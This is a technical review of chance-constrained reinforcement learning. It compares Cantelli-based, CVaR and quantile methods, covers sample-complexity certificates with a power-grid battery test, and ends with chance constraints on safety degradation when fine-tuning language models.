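With a cost limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, Cantelli's condition allows a mean cost of up to 56 at α = 5%. If the costs were Gaussian, the mean could be up to 84. At α = 0.1%, Cantelli's condition would require a mean below −200, so no policy with nonnegative costs and that standard deviation could satisfy it.

Cantelli's bound is the tightest possible from the mean and variance alone, because one distribution reaches it. At α = 5%, that distribution puts the cost 0.23 standard deviations below the mean on 95% of runs and 4.36 above it on the rest. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports the common criticism that only "pathological" distributions reach bounds of this kind. If the distribution has a single peak, the bound shrinks to four-ninths of its size, which lowers the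 margin at α = 5% from 4.36 to about 2.8 standard deviations.

### How the algorithm works

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a training algorithm called Canary on this condition. They square it to get

$$B\ =\ \Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\ \le\ 0 ,$$

and also require μ ≤ d, because squaring loses the sign. Without that second requirement, a policy with a mean cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 would pass with a limit of 10.

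The variance is E[C²] − μ², so the algorithm has to estimate the second moment, E[C²]. Reinforcement learning handles quantities that add up step by step, which C² does not seem to do. But if y is the cost accumulated before step t, then

$$C^2\ =\ \sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

For step costs of 2, 0 and 3, the terms are 4, 0 and 21, which add up to 25, the square of the total. The algorithm can therefore treat c² + 2yc as a second kind of cost, provided that the state includes y. Each training iteration then has four stages:

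1. Run the current policy, and average C and C² over the runs.
2. Use three critics to predict how a change in the policy would affect the reward, μ and B. The critics estimate future reward, future cost and the future sum of the second kind of cost. The term μ² is not an average over single runs, so the algorithm predicts μ first and squares the prediction.
3. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted B at or below zero and the predicted μ at or below d.
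4. Update the critics to match the results of the new runs.

Like CPO, Canary searches only within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. Predictions from the current policy's runs become unreliable for a very different policy. If no policy in the region satisfies μ ≤ d, Canary lowers the mean cost as far as it can. If the region can satisfy that condition but not the one on B, it lowers B instead. It tries to increase reward only when the region contains a policy that meets both conditions.

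### What the theory guarantees during training

The predictions can be wrong, so a new policy may break the constraints even though its predicted values meet them. Tangri and Calliess bound the size of the miss. For the mean, they prove that

$$\mu_{\text{new}}\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A ,$$

where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount on costs, and A is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. A similar but longer bound applies to B.

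These bounds are very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of A is about 1,400. The experiments did not discount costs, and at γ = 1 the factor is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit for the version tested. The theorem also does not account for errors in the critics or in the estimated moments, and the bound on B does not cover the recovery updates.

### Why the estimates are less noisy

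The stronger argument for Canary is that its estimates are less noisy when violations are rare. If a policy has a violation probability of 0.5% and α is 2%, about five of 1,000 runs contribute to a count of violations and about 20 to an average over the worst 2%. Every run with a nonzero cost contributes to the mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some regularity conditions, an estimate's variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated is inversely proportional to the number of runs that contribute to it. In measurements on one of their tasks, the relative noise grew for the other two methods as α shrank but stayed flat for Canary.

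The advantage shrinks as runs with a cost become rarer, and it disappears once they make up a fraction α or less of all runs. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, the crash rate determines both the mean and the variance, so estimating them amounts to counting crashes again.

### Three tasks and four competitors

Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks with α = 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The cost limits were 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake.

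CPO limited the counted violation rate directly. CVaR-CPO and CPPO limited the average cost of the worst 2% of runs, using a trust region and a Lagrange multiplier respectively, and PPO had no constraint. Each cell gives the violation rate, the share of training runs with a rate of at most 2%, and the reward, all based on the second half of training:

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
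| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.00 |
| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate also fluctuated least, but this reduced its reward. On EcoAnt, it earned 40% of the reward that CPO did. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept just as many training runs safe as Canary and earned 60% more reward.

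The comparison would be more informative at equal levels of safety. On EcoAnt, CPO had a target violation rate of 2% and ended at 3%, so a stricter target might have brought it under 2% with more reward than Canary's 81. The researchers did not test a stricter target. They did search for better CPPO settings, but on IcyLake all 12 combinations still ended with violation rates between 32% and 37%.

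Canary did not meet its condition on two of the tasks. At α = 2%, the mean cost has to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit, but the median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were below 2% because the costs were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows, so the inequality alone does not explain the result.

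The costs were also far from Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would have predicted about one violation in a billion runs on EcoAnt, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. A designer would therefore have had little reason to trust a result based on the 2.05 standard deviations in the Gaussian column.

### When the mean and variance are themselves estimates

Cantelli's inequality requires the true mean and variance of the cost, but only estimates are available during training. Even for Gaussian costs, a standard deviation estimated from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%. The condition multiplies that error by 7 at α = 2%, which shifts the required mean by more than one standard deviation. At α = 0.1%, the shift is about five standard deviations.

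Rare disasters cause a worse problem. Suppose a policy has a cost of 50 on 97% of runs and 200 on the other 3%, with a limit of 150 and α = 2%. More than half of all batches of 20 runs contain only costs of 50. The estimated standard deviation is then zero and the policy appears safe, although the true value of μ + 7σ is 234. In this example, the ordinary runs give no information about the expensive ones, so measuring their spread is no better than counting violations.

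*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart, 2015) proves a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the two-sided relative of Cantelli's, that allows for estimation error. It assumes only independent samples from one distribution, and it approaches the usual bound as the number of samples grows. No bound of this kind can go below 1/(N + 1) after N runs, because for some distributions the next run has that chance of having a far higher cost than all the earlier ones. A bound of 2% therefore requires at least 49 runs. Canary uses the estimated mean and variance without correcting for estimation error.

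### The average cost of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst α share of runs, is a less demanding surrogate. Keeping CVaR at or below d guarantees the chance constraint, because the lowest cost among those worst runs cannot exceed their average, and every other run costs no more than that lowest cost.

The converse does not hold. Suppose the five highest costs in 100 runs are 8, 9, 9, 10 and 24, and the limit is 12. Their average is exactly 12, so the runs only just meet the CVaR constraint at α = 5%. Yet only one run exceeded the limit, and the chance constraint would have allowed four more.

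*Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) explains the same implication by replacing the 0-or-1 violation record with a ramp that lies above it. For a ramp that starts at some cost η below d,

$$\Pr(C>d)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E[\max(0,\,C-\eta)]}{d-\eta}.$$

Requiring the right side to be at most α, and rearranging, gives

$$\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E[\max(0,\,C-\eta)]\ \le\ d .$$

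The smallest value of the left side, over all η, is the CVaR. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes this as the tightest convex approximation that guarantees the chance constraint. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) agrees but adds that the resulting solutions are often overly conservative. Convexity makes a problem easier to solve when cost is a convex function of the decision. Cost is rarely a convex function of a neural network's parameters, so reinforcement learning benefits mainly from the slope of the ramp.

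Chow and colleagues developed algorithms for both constraints and compared them on a buyer who must decide when to purchase. At each of up to 20 steps the price either doubles, with probability 65%, or halves, and waiting has a small cost. Either the total cost had to stay below 3 with probability 95%, or the worst 5% of totals had to average at most 3. The researchers used 500,000 sampled trajectories. Their actor-critic algorithms, which learn with a critic, gave these results:

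| Constraint | Average cost | 95% quantile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

The chance-constrained policy kept its quantile below 3 while its worst runs averaged 4, which the constraint permits. Its higher average cost is more surprising, because every policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. The looser constraint should therefore have allowed an average cost at least as low, so training must have settled on a poor policy. Chow and colleagues attribute the slack in their constraints to local optima.

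CVaR is hard to estimate when α is small. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* notes that a CVaR estimated from samples may not guarantee the chance constraint. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) learn the quantiles of future cost and prove that a root-mean-square error of e in the quantiles can cause an error of up to e/√α in the CVaR. That is 4.5e at α = 5% and 32e at 0.1%. Their algorithm had the lowest average cost on 7 of 10 standard tasks, but average cost does not measure how often a run exceeded the limit. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) calls direct updates with the CVaR gradient "fragile" and combines the constraint with PPO's more stable updates.

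### Keeping the original constraint

A third group of methods works with the quantile, which is equivalent to the chance constraint and so gives up no reward in principle. Jung and colleagues were the first to apply policy gradients to a quantile constraint, using a learned distribution of the total cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do without that distribution. Their method, TQPO, keeps a running estimate of the (1 − α)-quantile q from sampled costs. The gradient of the quantile is

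$$\nabla_\theta q\ =\ -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta F(q)}{f(q)},$$

where F(q) is the probability that the cost is at most q, and f(q) is the probability density there. The density is hard to estimate but never negative, so TQPO leaves it out, which changes the length of the step and not its direction. The score-function method supplies ∇F(q), and the agent in effect earns a bonus of λ when the cost stays at or below q. (The update printed in the paper subtracts this bonus, which would favour expensive runs, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.)

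This provides a training signal even when a safe policy produces no violations, because about 5% of its runs always cost more than its own 95% quantile.

The multiplier λ grows with q − d, so it can grow too large early in training, as can a multiplier driven by violation counts. TQPO therefore "tilts" the step sizes. λ rises slowly while most of the recent quantiles are above the limit, and once q drops below the limit, λ falls roughly ten times as fast for the same error.

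Li and colleagues tested it on three Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 15 in a 1,000-step run, where each step with a collision costs 1. Each cell gives the average return and the share of safe runs over five training runs:

| Task and required safety | Jung and colleagues' method | TQPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, 90% | 8.6; 92% | 16.1; 89% |
| Fixed obstacles, 95% | 2.1; 97% | 14.2; 95% |
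| Random goals, 90% | 10.0; 91% | 14.4; 90% |
| Random goals, 95% | 3.5; 97% | 12.5; 94% |
| Moving obstacles, 90% | 0.33; 92% | 0.77; 90% |
| Moving obstacles, 95% | −1.43; 94% | −0.66; 93% |

A method that limited the expected cost kept the average cost near 15 but was safe in fewer than 70% of runs. TQPO came much closer to the required safety level and earned more reward than the older quantile method in every setting. It still fell slightly short of that level in three of the six settings, so the claim that it "fully meets safety requirements" is too strong.

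The tilt accounts for much of the gain. With random goals and a 95% safety requirement, TQPO without the tilt earned 5.3, while the older method with the tilt earned 8.0. The convergence proof offers little reassurance because it assumes that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which does not hold for a neural network.

### Surrogate or direct constraint?

Supporters of surrogates can cite Canary's results at α = 2%, where counting violations failed on all three tasks. They also object that a limit on the probability of a violation treats a cost slightly over the threshold the same as a disaster. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, so it uses CVaR. A designer who shares this view wants to limit CVaR itself, not just use it to bound the probability of a violation.

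Cantelli's condition depends on severity partly through the variance, which also rises when some runs have unusually low costs. A policy with a cost of 9 on every run satisfies the condition for a limit of 10. If the cost of half its runs drops to 1, the mean falls to 5 but the standard deviation rises to 4. At α = 5% the left side of the condition is then 22.4, so the policy fails even though no run has a cost above 9. CVaR, by contrast, never rises when the cost of some runs falls.

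Proponents of direct constraints argue that a designer who allows a 2% chance of a violation should not have to give up reward to reach 0.2%. Chen and colleagues argue that the direct constraint offers a better trade-off between reward and safety. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that its own surrogate, a limit on a sum of per-step costs, is sufficient for the chance constraint but not equivalent to it.

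A direct constraint is the better choice for collisions, because the mean and variance add almost nothing to a count. For energy, wear or money, a surrogate gives a steadier signal, and its α can be tuned. In a separate IcyLake test with 500 training runs, Canary's violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of the chosen α. A designer who wants a 2% violation rate could therefore start by training with α = 4%, then count violations on fresh runs.

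## How many samples a guaranteed bound needs: Bellman certificates and a power-grid test

Counting violations on fresh runs certifies one finished policy. If that policy fails, the designer has to train another and count again, because the first policy's runs do not show how often the second would break the limit. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) ways to assign an action to each state, too many to find the best safe policy by testing each one.

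Yi, Lu and Wu (2026), in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use one set of samples to build a model that can evaluate every policy. Their method samples the next state N times for each combination of a state and an action, and estimates the transition probabilities from these samples. It then simulates every deterministic policy in the estimated model, keeps those whose violation rate is at most α, and selects the one with the highest return. A computer still has to simulate all 10⁷⁰ policies.

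The method also has to classify every policy correctly as safe or unsafe, so the number of samples it needs grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between α and any policy's violation probability. Among 10⁷⁰ policies, some probably have violation probabilities extremely close to α, which would make Δ tiny. The method also needs more samples when the total costs can cluster more densely, because a small error in the model can then move a whole cluster of runs across the limit.

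Lu and Yi avoid the sorting problem by calculating an upper bound on each policy's violation probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. If the bound for a borderline policy is too high, the algorithm rejects the policy without deciding whether it is safe.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Since the risk under a limit on total cost depends on what the agent has already spent, Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state, in whole units:

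1. Choose a horizon H so long that the discounted cost after it cannot exceed a small tail allowance, and subtract this allowance from the limit d.
2. Divide the rest of the limit into equal units and round down.
3. At each step, convert the discounted cost into units, round up, and subtract the result from the budget.
4. If the budget falls below zero, mark the run as failed for good.

In the power-grid test described below, the limit is 0.30, the tail allowance 0.005 and the unit 0.0015, so each run starts with 196 units. With γ = 0.85, a cost of 0.1 at the sixth step has a discounted value of 0.044 and uses up 30 units.

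The rounding is always conservative, so a run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the true limit, though the reverse is not guaranteed. Over the grid test's 48 steps, rounding and the tail allowance can together cause an error of up to 0.077, about a quarter of the limit. The error is usually smaller because steps without a cost add nothing to it. Still, a policy whose costs often end just below the limit can fail the rounded test even if the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly.

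The probability of failing from a given point now depends only on the state s, the remaining budget b and the time h. It can be calculated backwards from the end of the run:

$$q_h(s,b)\ =\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q_{h+1}(s',b').$$

Here a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget left after that action. At the horizon, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. This backward calculation is called a Bellman recursion.

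### A machine that can overheat

Suppose a machine is either cool or hot and runs for two steps. Each step that ends with the machine hot costs 1, and the total cost may not exceed 1, so a violation means the machine is hot after each of the two steps. The operator can run it fast or slowly.

The designer samples each of the four state-action pairs 1,000 times. When the machine runs fast, it goes from cool to hot in 20% of samples and stays hot in 50%. When it runs slowly, it stays hot in 20%. The table gives the violation probabilities for the policy "always fast":

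| State and remaining budget | One step left: estimate | One step left: worst case | Two steps left: estimate | Two steps left: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15.2% |
| Cool, 0 | 20% | 26.4% | 36% | 45.9% |
| Hot, 1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 33.0% |
| Hot, 0 | 50% | 57.5% | 60% | 68.7% |

The machine starts cool with a budget of 1. It has an estimated 20% chance of becoming hot in the first step, which would leave no budget and a 50% risk of exceeding the limit in the second step. If it stays cool, it can no longer exceed the limit. The estimated violation probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

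The worst-case columns allow for error in the observed frequencies. For each state-action pair, Lu and Yi consider all transition probabilities p that could plausibly have produced the observed frequencies p̂. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p̂ ln(p̂/p) over the possible next states. For 95% confidence, the set contains every p with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \kappa\ =\ \frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(|S||A|/0.05)}{n},$$

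where n is the number of samples per pair, k is the largest possible number of next states, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the example, the set extends from the observed 20% up to 26.4%, and from 50% up to 57.5%. The recursion uses the most harmful permitted value at every entry, so the certificate for "always fast" is 0.264 × 0.575, or 15.2%.

If α is 12%, the algorithm cannot accept this policy yet, even though its estimated risk is 10%. With the same frequencies in 10,000 samples per pair, the certificate would fall to 11.6% and the policy would pass. Another policy runs the machine fast when it is cool and slowly when it is hot. The original 1,000 samples per pair are enough to certify that this policy's violation probability is at most 7.0%.

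### Why one data set covers every policy

The method needs confidence sets only for the transition probabilities, one for each state-action pair. If all the sets contain the true probabilities, the certificates hold for every policy at once, including one that the algorithm picks after seeing the data. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions therefore needs 500 confidence statements to be true, instead of one for each of its roughly 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies.

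Errors also build up more slowly over time than one might expect. The KL divergence between the estimated and true distributions of whole runs is at most H times κ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most

$$\sqrt{H\kappa/2}.$$

Since κ shrinks roughly as 1/n, the error in a violation probability is roughly proportional to √(H/n), so getting it below ρ takes about H/ρ² samples per pair. The horizon H is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), and errors in the return are larger by the same factor. Estimating the return to within ε therefore takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair.

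### The upper and lower bounds

Adding these two requirements gives Lu and Yi's main result. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor of k, the total number of samples needed is

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2}\ +\ \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With this many samples, the algorithm returns a policy that meets the original chance constraint, with the chosen confidence. Its return is at most ε below that of the best policy with a safety margin of ρ, meaning a rounded violation probability of at most α − ρ. (If the planning step is only approximately optimal, its error adds to ε.)

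For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each of the two terms is 5 × 10⁷, so the total is 10⁸, or 200,000 samples per state-action pair. This omits the constants in the proof. With them included, 95% confidence and two possible next states, the requirement is about 900 million samples per pair, or 4.5 × 10¹¹ in total.

The certificate is valid for any n, so the safety guarantee for a returned policy holds even with fewer samples than these. With too few samples, the worst cases are so pessimistic that no policy passes, and the algorithm returns "unresolved". With the full number of samples, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a good policy.

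Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns from such samples needs at least this many, again apart from constants and logarithms. To prove this, they construct problems in which one action in each state avoids failure slightly more often than the others. For the safety term, the difference per step is of order ρ/H, and finding the best action takes about H/ρ² samples of each action in each state.

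The lower bound applies more narrowly than the numerical example suggests. At γ = 0.9, the proof requires ρ below about 0.002 and ε below about 0.0012. The hard safety problems used in the proof also allow violations in about 22% of runs. When α is much smaller, violation counts vary less, so a method designed for rare violations might need fewer samples.

### Is a chance constraint more expensive than an average?

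For expected costs, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved upper and lower bounds in a similar setting. This table compares the leading terms for the same numerical example, writing S and A for the numbers of states and actions:

| Constraint | Leading terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, with certificates | SA[(1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² + (1−γ)⁻¹ρ⁻²] | 10⁸ |
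| Chance constraint, simulating every policy | S²A(1−γ)⁻⁴(ε⁻² + ρ⁻²) | 5 × 10¹² |
| Expected cost, may miss its limit by ε | SA(1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Expected cost, must meet its limit | SA(1−γ)⁻⁵ε⁻²ζ⁻² | 5 × 10⁹ if ζ = 1 |

The second row is an earlier result by Yi and colleagues, which Lu and Yi translated into their own notation. In the last row, ζ is the Slater constant, the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy.

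Lu and Yi conclude that a chance constraint need not require more samples than an expected-cost constraint. The reward terms support this because they match those for an expected-cost constraint that may be violated slightly. The safety terms are harder to compare, as Lu and Yi acknowledge. Vaswani and colleagues compare their policy with the best one that meets the constraint, while Lu and Yi compare theirs with the best one that meets it by a margin of ρ. Suppose α is 10%, ρ is 1%, and the best safe policy has a violation probability of 9.5%. Lu and Yi's comparison excludes that policy because its violation probability is above 9%, and the next best deterministic policy may earn much less.

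The certificates have the advantage that the same samples can check several constraints. For expected costs, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of samples that grows in proportion to the number of constraints, or to its cube if the policy must meet every limit exactly. Lu and Yi's model-based bound does not grow with the number of constraints, although more constraints make planning harder.

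### Few successors and a simulator that can start anywhere

The bound assumes that each state-action pair can lead to only a few next states, at most k. The factor k has little effect on the bound when it is 2 or 4. If any state can follow any other, k equals the number of states, and the bound grows with the square of that number, as the earlier one does. The new bound therefore needs this assumption to improve the dependence on the number of states, but not to improve the dependence on γ.

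The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state and apply any action. A grid operator cannot put a real network into a state of extreme demand with an empty battery 5,000 times. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes this requirement for expected costs. Its algorithm learns from ordinary runs and needs about SAH³/ε² runs of H steps each if small violations are acceptable. Lu and Yi do not have a comparable result for chance constraints.

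Their guarantee covers only deterministic policies, although a random one can earn more under a chance constraint.

### Few samples can still mean a lot of computing

The theorem assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds the best certified policy after the data has been collected. The theorem covers the number of samples but not the oracle's running time, which may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

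Lu and Yi prove that exact planning is NP-hard by turning the knapsack problem into a chance-constrained decision problem. In the knapsack problem, a traveller wants to pack the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. In the decision problem, the agent takes or skips one item at each step. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the limit on total cost. An efficient exact planner would therefore solve every knapsack problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This example has no randomness or unknown probabilities, so more samples would not help.

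Adding the budget to the state can also make the state space enormous, because a budget only 12 digits long can have almost a trillion possible remaining values. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study whether some policy can keep the total cost within given bounds with a given probability. They prove that this problem is EXP-complete, so in the worst case computing time must grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

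Rounding reduces this number. In the grid test, the table for one policy has 176 states, 198 budget values and 48 time steps, or about 1.7 million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. Searching through the policies is harder. If the transition probabilities were known and the policy could be random, the rounded problem would be a linear program, because a run can enter the failed state only once. Requiring a deterministic policy means the problem can no longer be solved as a linear program.

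Approximate planning is more promising. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time approximation for chance-constrained policies in known models. The policy it finds collects at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the constraint, but may exceed the constraint by a small chosen amount. The method gives the agent an artificial risk budget to divide among the possible next states. Finding the best division exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the method rounds the shares.

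### Learning without a model

Lu and Yi's second method learns a randomized policy directly from runs, without estimating transition probabilities. The policy's inputs are the current state, the time and the remaining budget. Training uses score-function gradients and reduces their noise by updating earlier gradient estimates instead of starting from scratch. The target violation probability is α − 2ρ, which leaves a margin for error.

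The theory guarantees only that, on average, the candidate nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The number of samples needed to bring the error in these conditions down to ε grows as 1/ε³. A policy can nearly satisfy the conditions and still be far from the best one, or slightly violate the constraint. The algorithm therefore returns the candidate only if it passes the final test on fresh runs, described earlier. For one constraint and 95% confidence, the test takes 2 ln(40)/ρ² runs, and the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 must be at most α.

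### A synthetic test with 256 policies

Lu and Yi tried both methods on an artificial problem in which an agent moves through eight states. In each state, it chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0.45 and a risky one with a reward between 0.72 and 0.87. The safe action has a 0.2% chance of leading to a bad state, and the risky one has a chance between 1.4% and 4.0%. Because costs are discounted, the agent breaks the limit only if it reaches the bad state within 13 steps. The probability of breaking the limit must be at most 13%.

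The eight choices give 256 deterministic policies, few enough to check every one. Lu and Yi repeated the learning 150 times for each sample size. With 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the certificate method never produced a policy. With 2,000, it produced a policy in 30 of the 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more, it did so in every trial. Every policy it produced met the chance constraint. With 8 million samples per pair, the average return was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best safe deterministic policy.

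A method based on expected cost earned only 3.908. To guarantee the chance constraint through Markov's inequality, it had to keep the expected cost below 0.065, which ruled out many safe policies. This result makes expected costs look worse than they are. With an undiscounted cost of 1 for entering the bad state within 13 steps, limiting the expected cost to 0.13 would be equivalent to the chance constraint.

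The model-free method used 168 million runs in training. It then picked one of its 250,000 intermediate policies at random, because the theory applies to a policy chosen this way. The chosen policy violated the limit in 12.62% of 602,267 fresh runs. Adding the margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, so the policy passed.

Its return was 4.295, less than the 4.362 of the last policy in training. Choosing the last policy would have lost the optimisation guarantee but not the safety guarantee, which depends only on the fresh test. With a true violation probability of 12.77%, the last policy would have passed that test about nine times in ten. Lu and Yi's best random policy, found numerically with the true model, had a return of 4.510, so training was still some way from the best return.

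### A battery on a 14-bus power grid

The larger test uses a simulation of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points (buses). A controller can charge or discharge a 48-megawatt-hour battery at bus 14 at 6 or 12 megawatts, or leave it idle. The state combines 11 charge levels, four times of day and four levels of demand, which makes 176 states and, with five actions, 880 state-action pairs.

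The reward is higher when operating costs are lower, and the safety cost measures how far the most heavily loaded line exceeds its rating. The total discounted safety cost may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. A line loaded to 15% above its rating in the first step is enough to bring the total to 0.30.

Lu and Yi compared 145 deterministic policies: one that leaves the battery idle and 144 that charge or discharge when demand and the battery's charge pass certain thresholds. They ran 60 trials for each sample size. The average returns for 3,750 and 4,000 samples follow from the numbers of trials that chose each policy:

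| Samples per pair | Total samples | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that chose the best safe policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880,000 | 0 of 60 | 0 | none |
| 1,500 | 1.32 million | 59 of 60 | 0 | 4.452 |
| 3,750 | 3.30 million | 60 of 60 | 8 | 4.454 |
| 4,000 | 3.52 million | 60 of 60 | 52 | 4.462 |
| 5,000 | 4.40 million | 60 of 60 | 60 | 4.464 |

Across all sample sizes, the certificate method produced 599 policies, and all of them met the rounded constraint under the true transition probabilities. The expected-cost method produced no policies with 10,000 samples per pair and needed 20,000 to produce one in every trial. With a million samples per pair, its return was 4.455. The certificate method needed far less data, but its return was only about 0.2% higher.

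With the experiment's horizon and margin, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 10 billion samples per pair, but 5,000 were enough for every trial to find the best policy. At 5,000 samples, the general bound on the error in a violation probability is 41 percentage points, but the certificates, which are calculated from the actual data, were much tighter.

The test has only 145 policies, which a computer can check one by one, so it does not address the problem of exponentially many policies. It also does not show whether certificates need fewer samples than direct testing in such a small case. Dividing 4.4 million samples equally among the policies would give each one about 630 runs of 48 steps. An estimated violation rate near 15% would then have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which might be precise enough if the best policy is not too close to the limit.

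A designer could also reduce the number of samples needed by using what is already known about the battery. Its next charge level follows from the current level and the action, and the time of day advances by itself. Only demand is random, and its distribution depends only on the time of day and the current demand. The 880 pairs therefore share 16 unknown distributions, so pooling their samples would give the same amount of data on each distribution with 1/55 as many samples.

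## Language models: limiting the share of safety failures

The battery controller's 880 state-action pairs fit in a table, but a language model can receive and produce almost any text, so a designer has to estimate its risk from a sample of prompts. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a run lasts one step. Outcomes vary because prompts differ and because the model usually picks each word or part of a word at random. A violation is a bad response, and α is the largest share of responses that the designer allows to be bad.

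*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task by teaching it to imitate stored answers. Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model receives no reward and generates no responses during training, so only the examples are sampled.

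### Counting the examples that get worse

The safety data consist of 5,000 prompts, each with an acceptable answer. For prompt x and stored answer y, the degradation compares the fine-tuned model π with a reference model, which is the same model before fine-tuning:

$$\Delta\ =\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ -\ \log \pi(y\mid x).$$

If the reference model gives the stored answer a probability of 0.20 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.18, Δ is 0.105. Real answers are dozens of words long and have far smaller probabilities, but Δ depends only on their ratio. An example counts as a violation if Δ is above a threshold τ, and at most a share α of the examples may be violations. The experiments used τ = 0.1, which corresponds to a fall in probability of about 10%, and α = 5%, which allows up to 250 violations among the 5,000 examples.

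The count has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace each 0-or-1 record with a ramp that is never below it:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)\big)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

They set β to 10. Since 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ, each example contributes ten times its degradation, or zero if it improved. The last column below shows how many examples could degrade by that amount if no others degraded.

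| Degradation Δ | Violation record | Contribution to the ramp | Largest permitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 (the threshold) | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5% |

The violation rate can therefore approach 5% only if every violation is barely over the threshold and no other example gets worse. If all 5,000 examples got worse by 0.01, there would be no violations, but the ramp would average 0.1, twice the limit.

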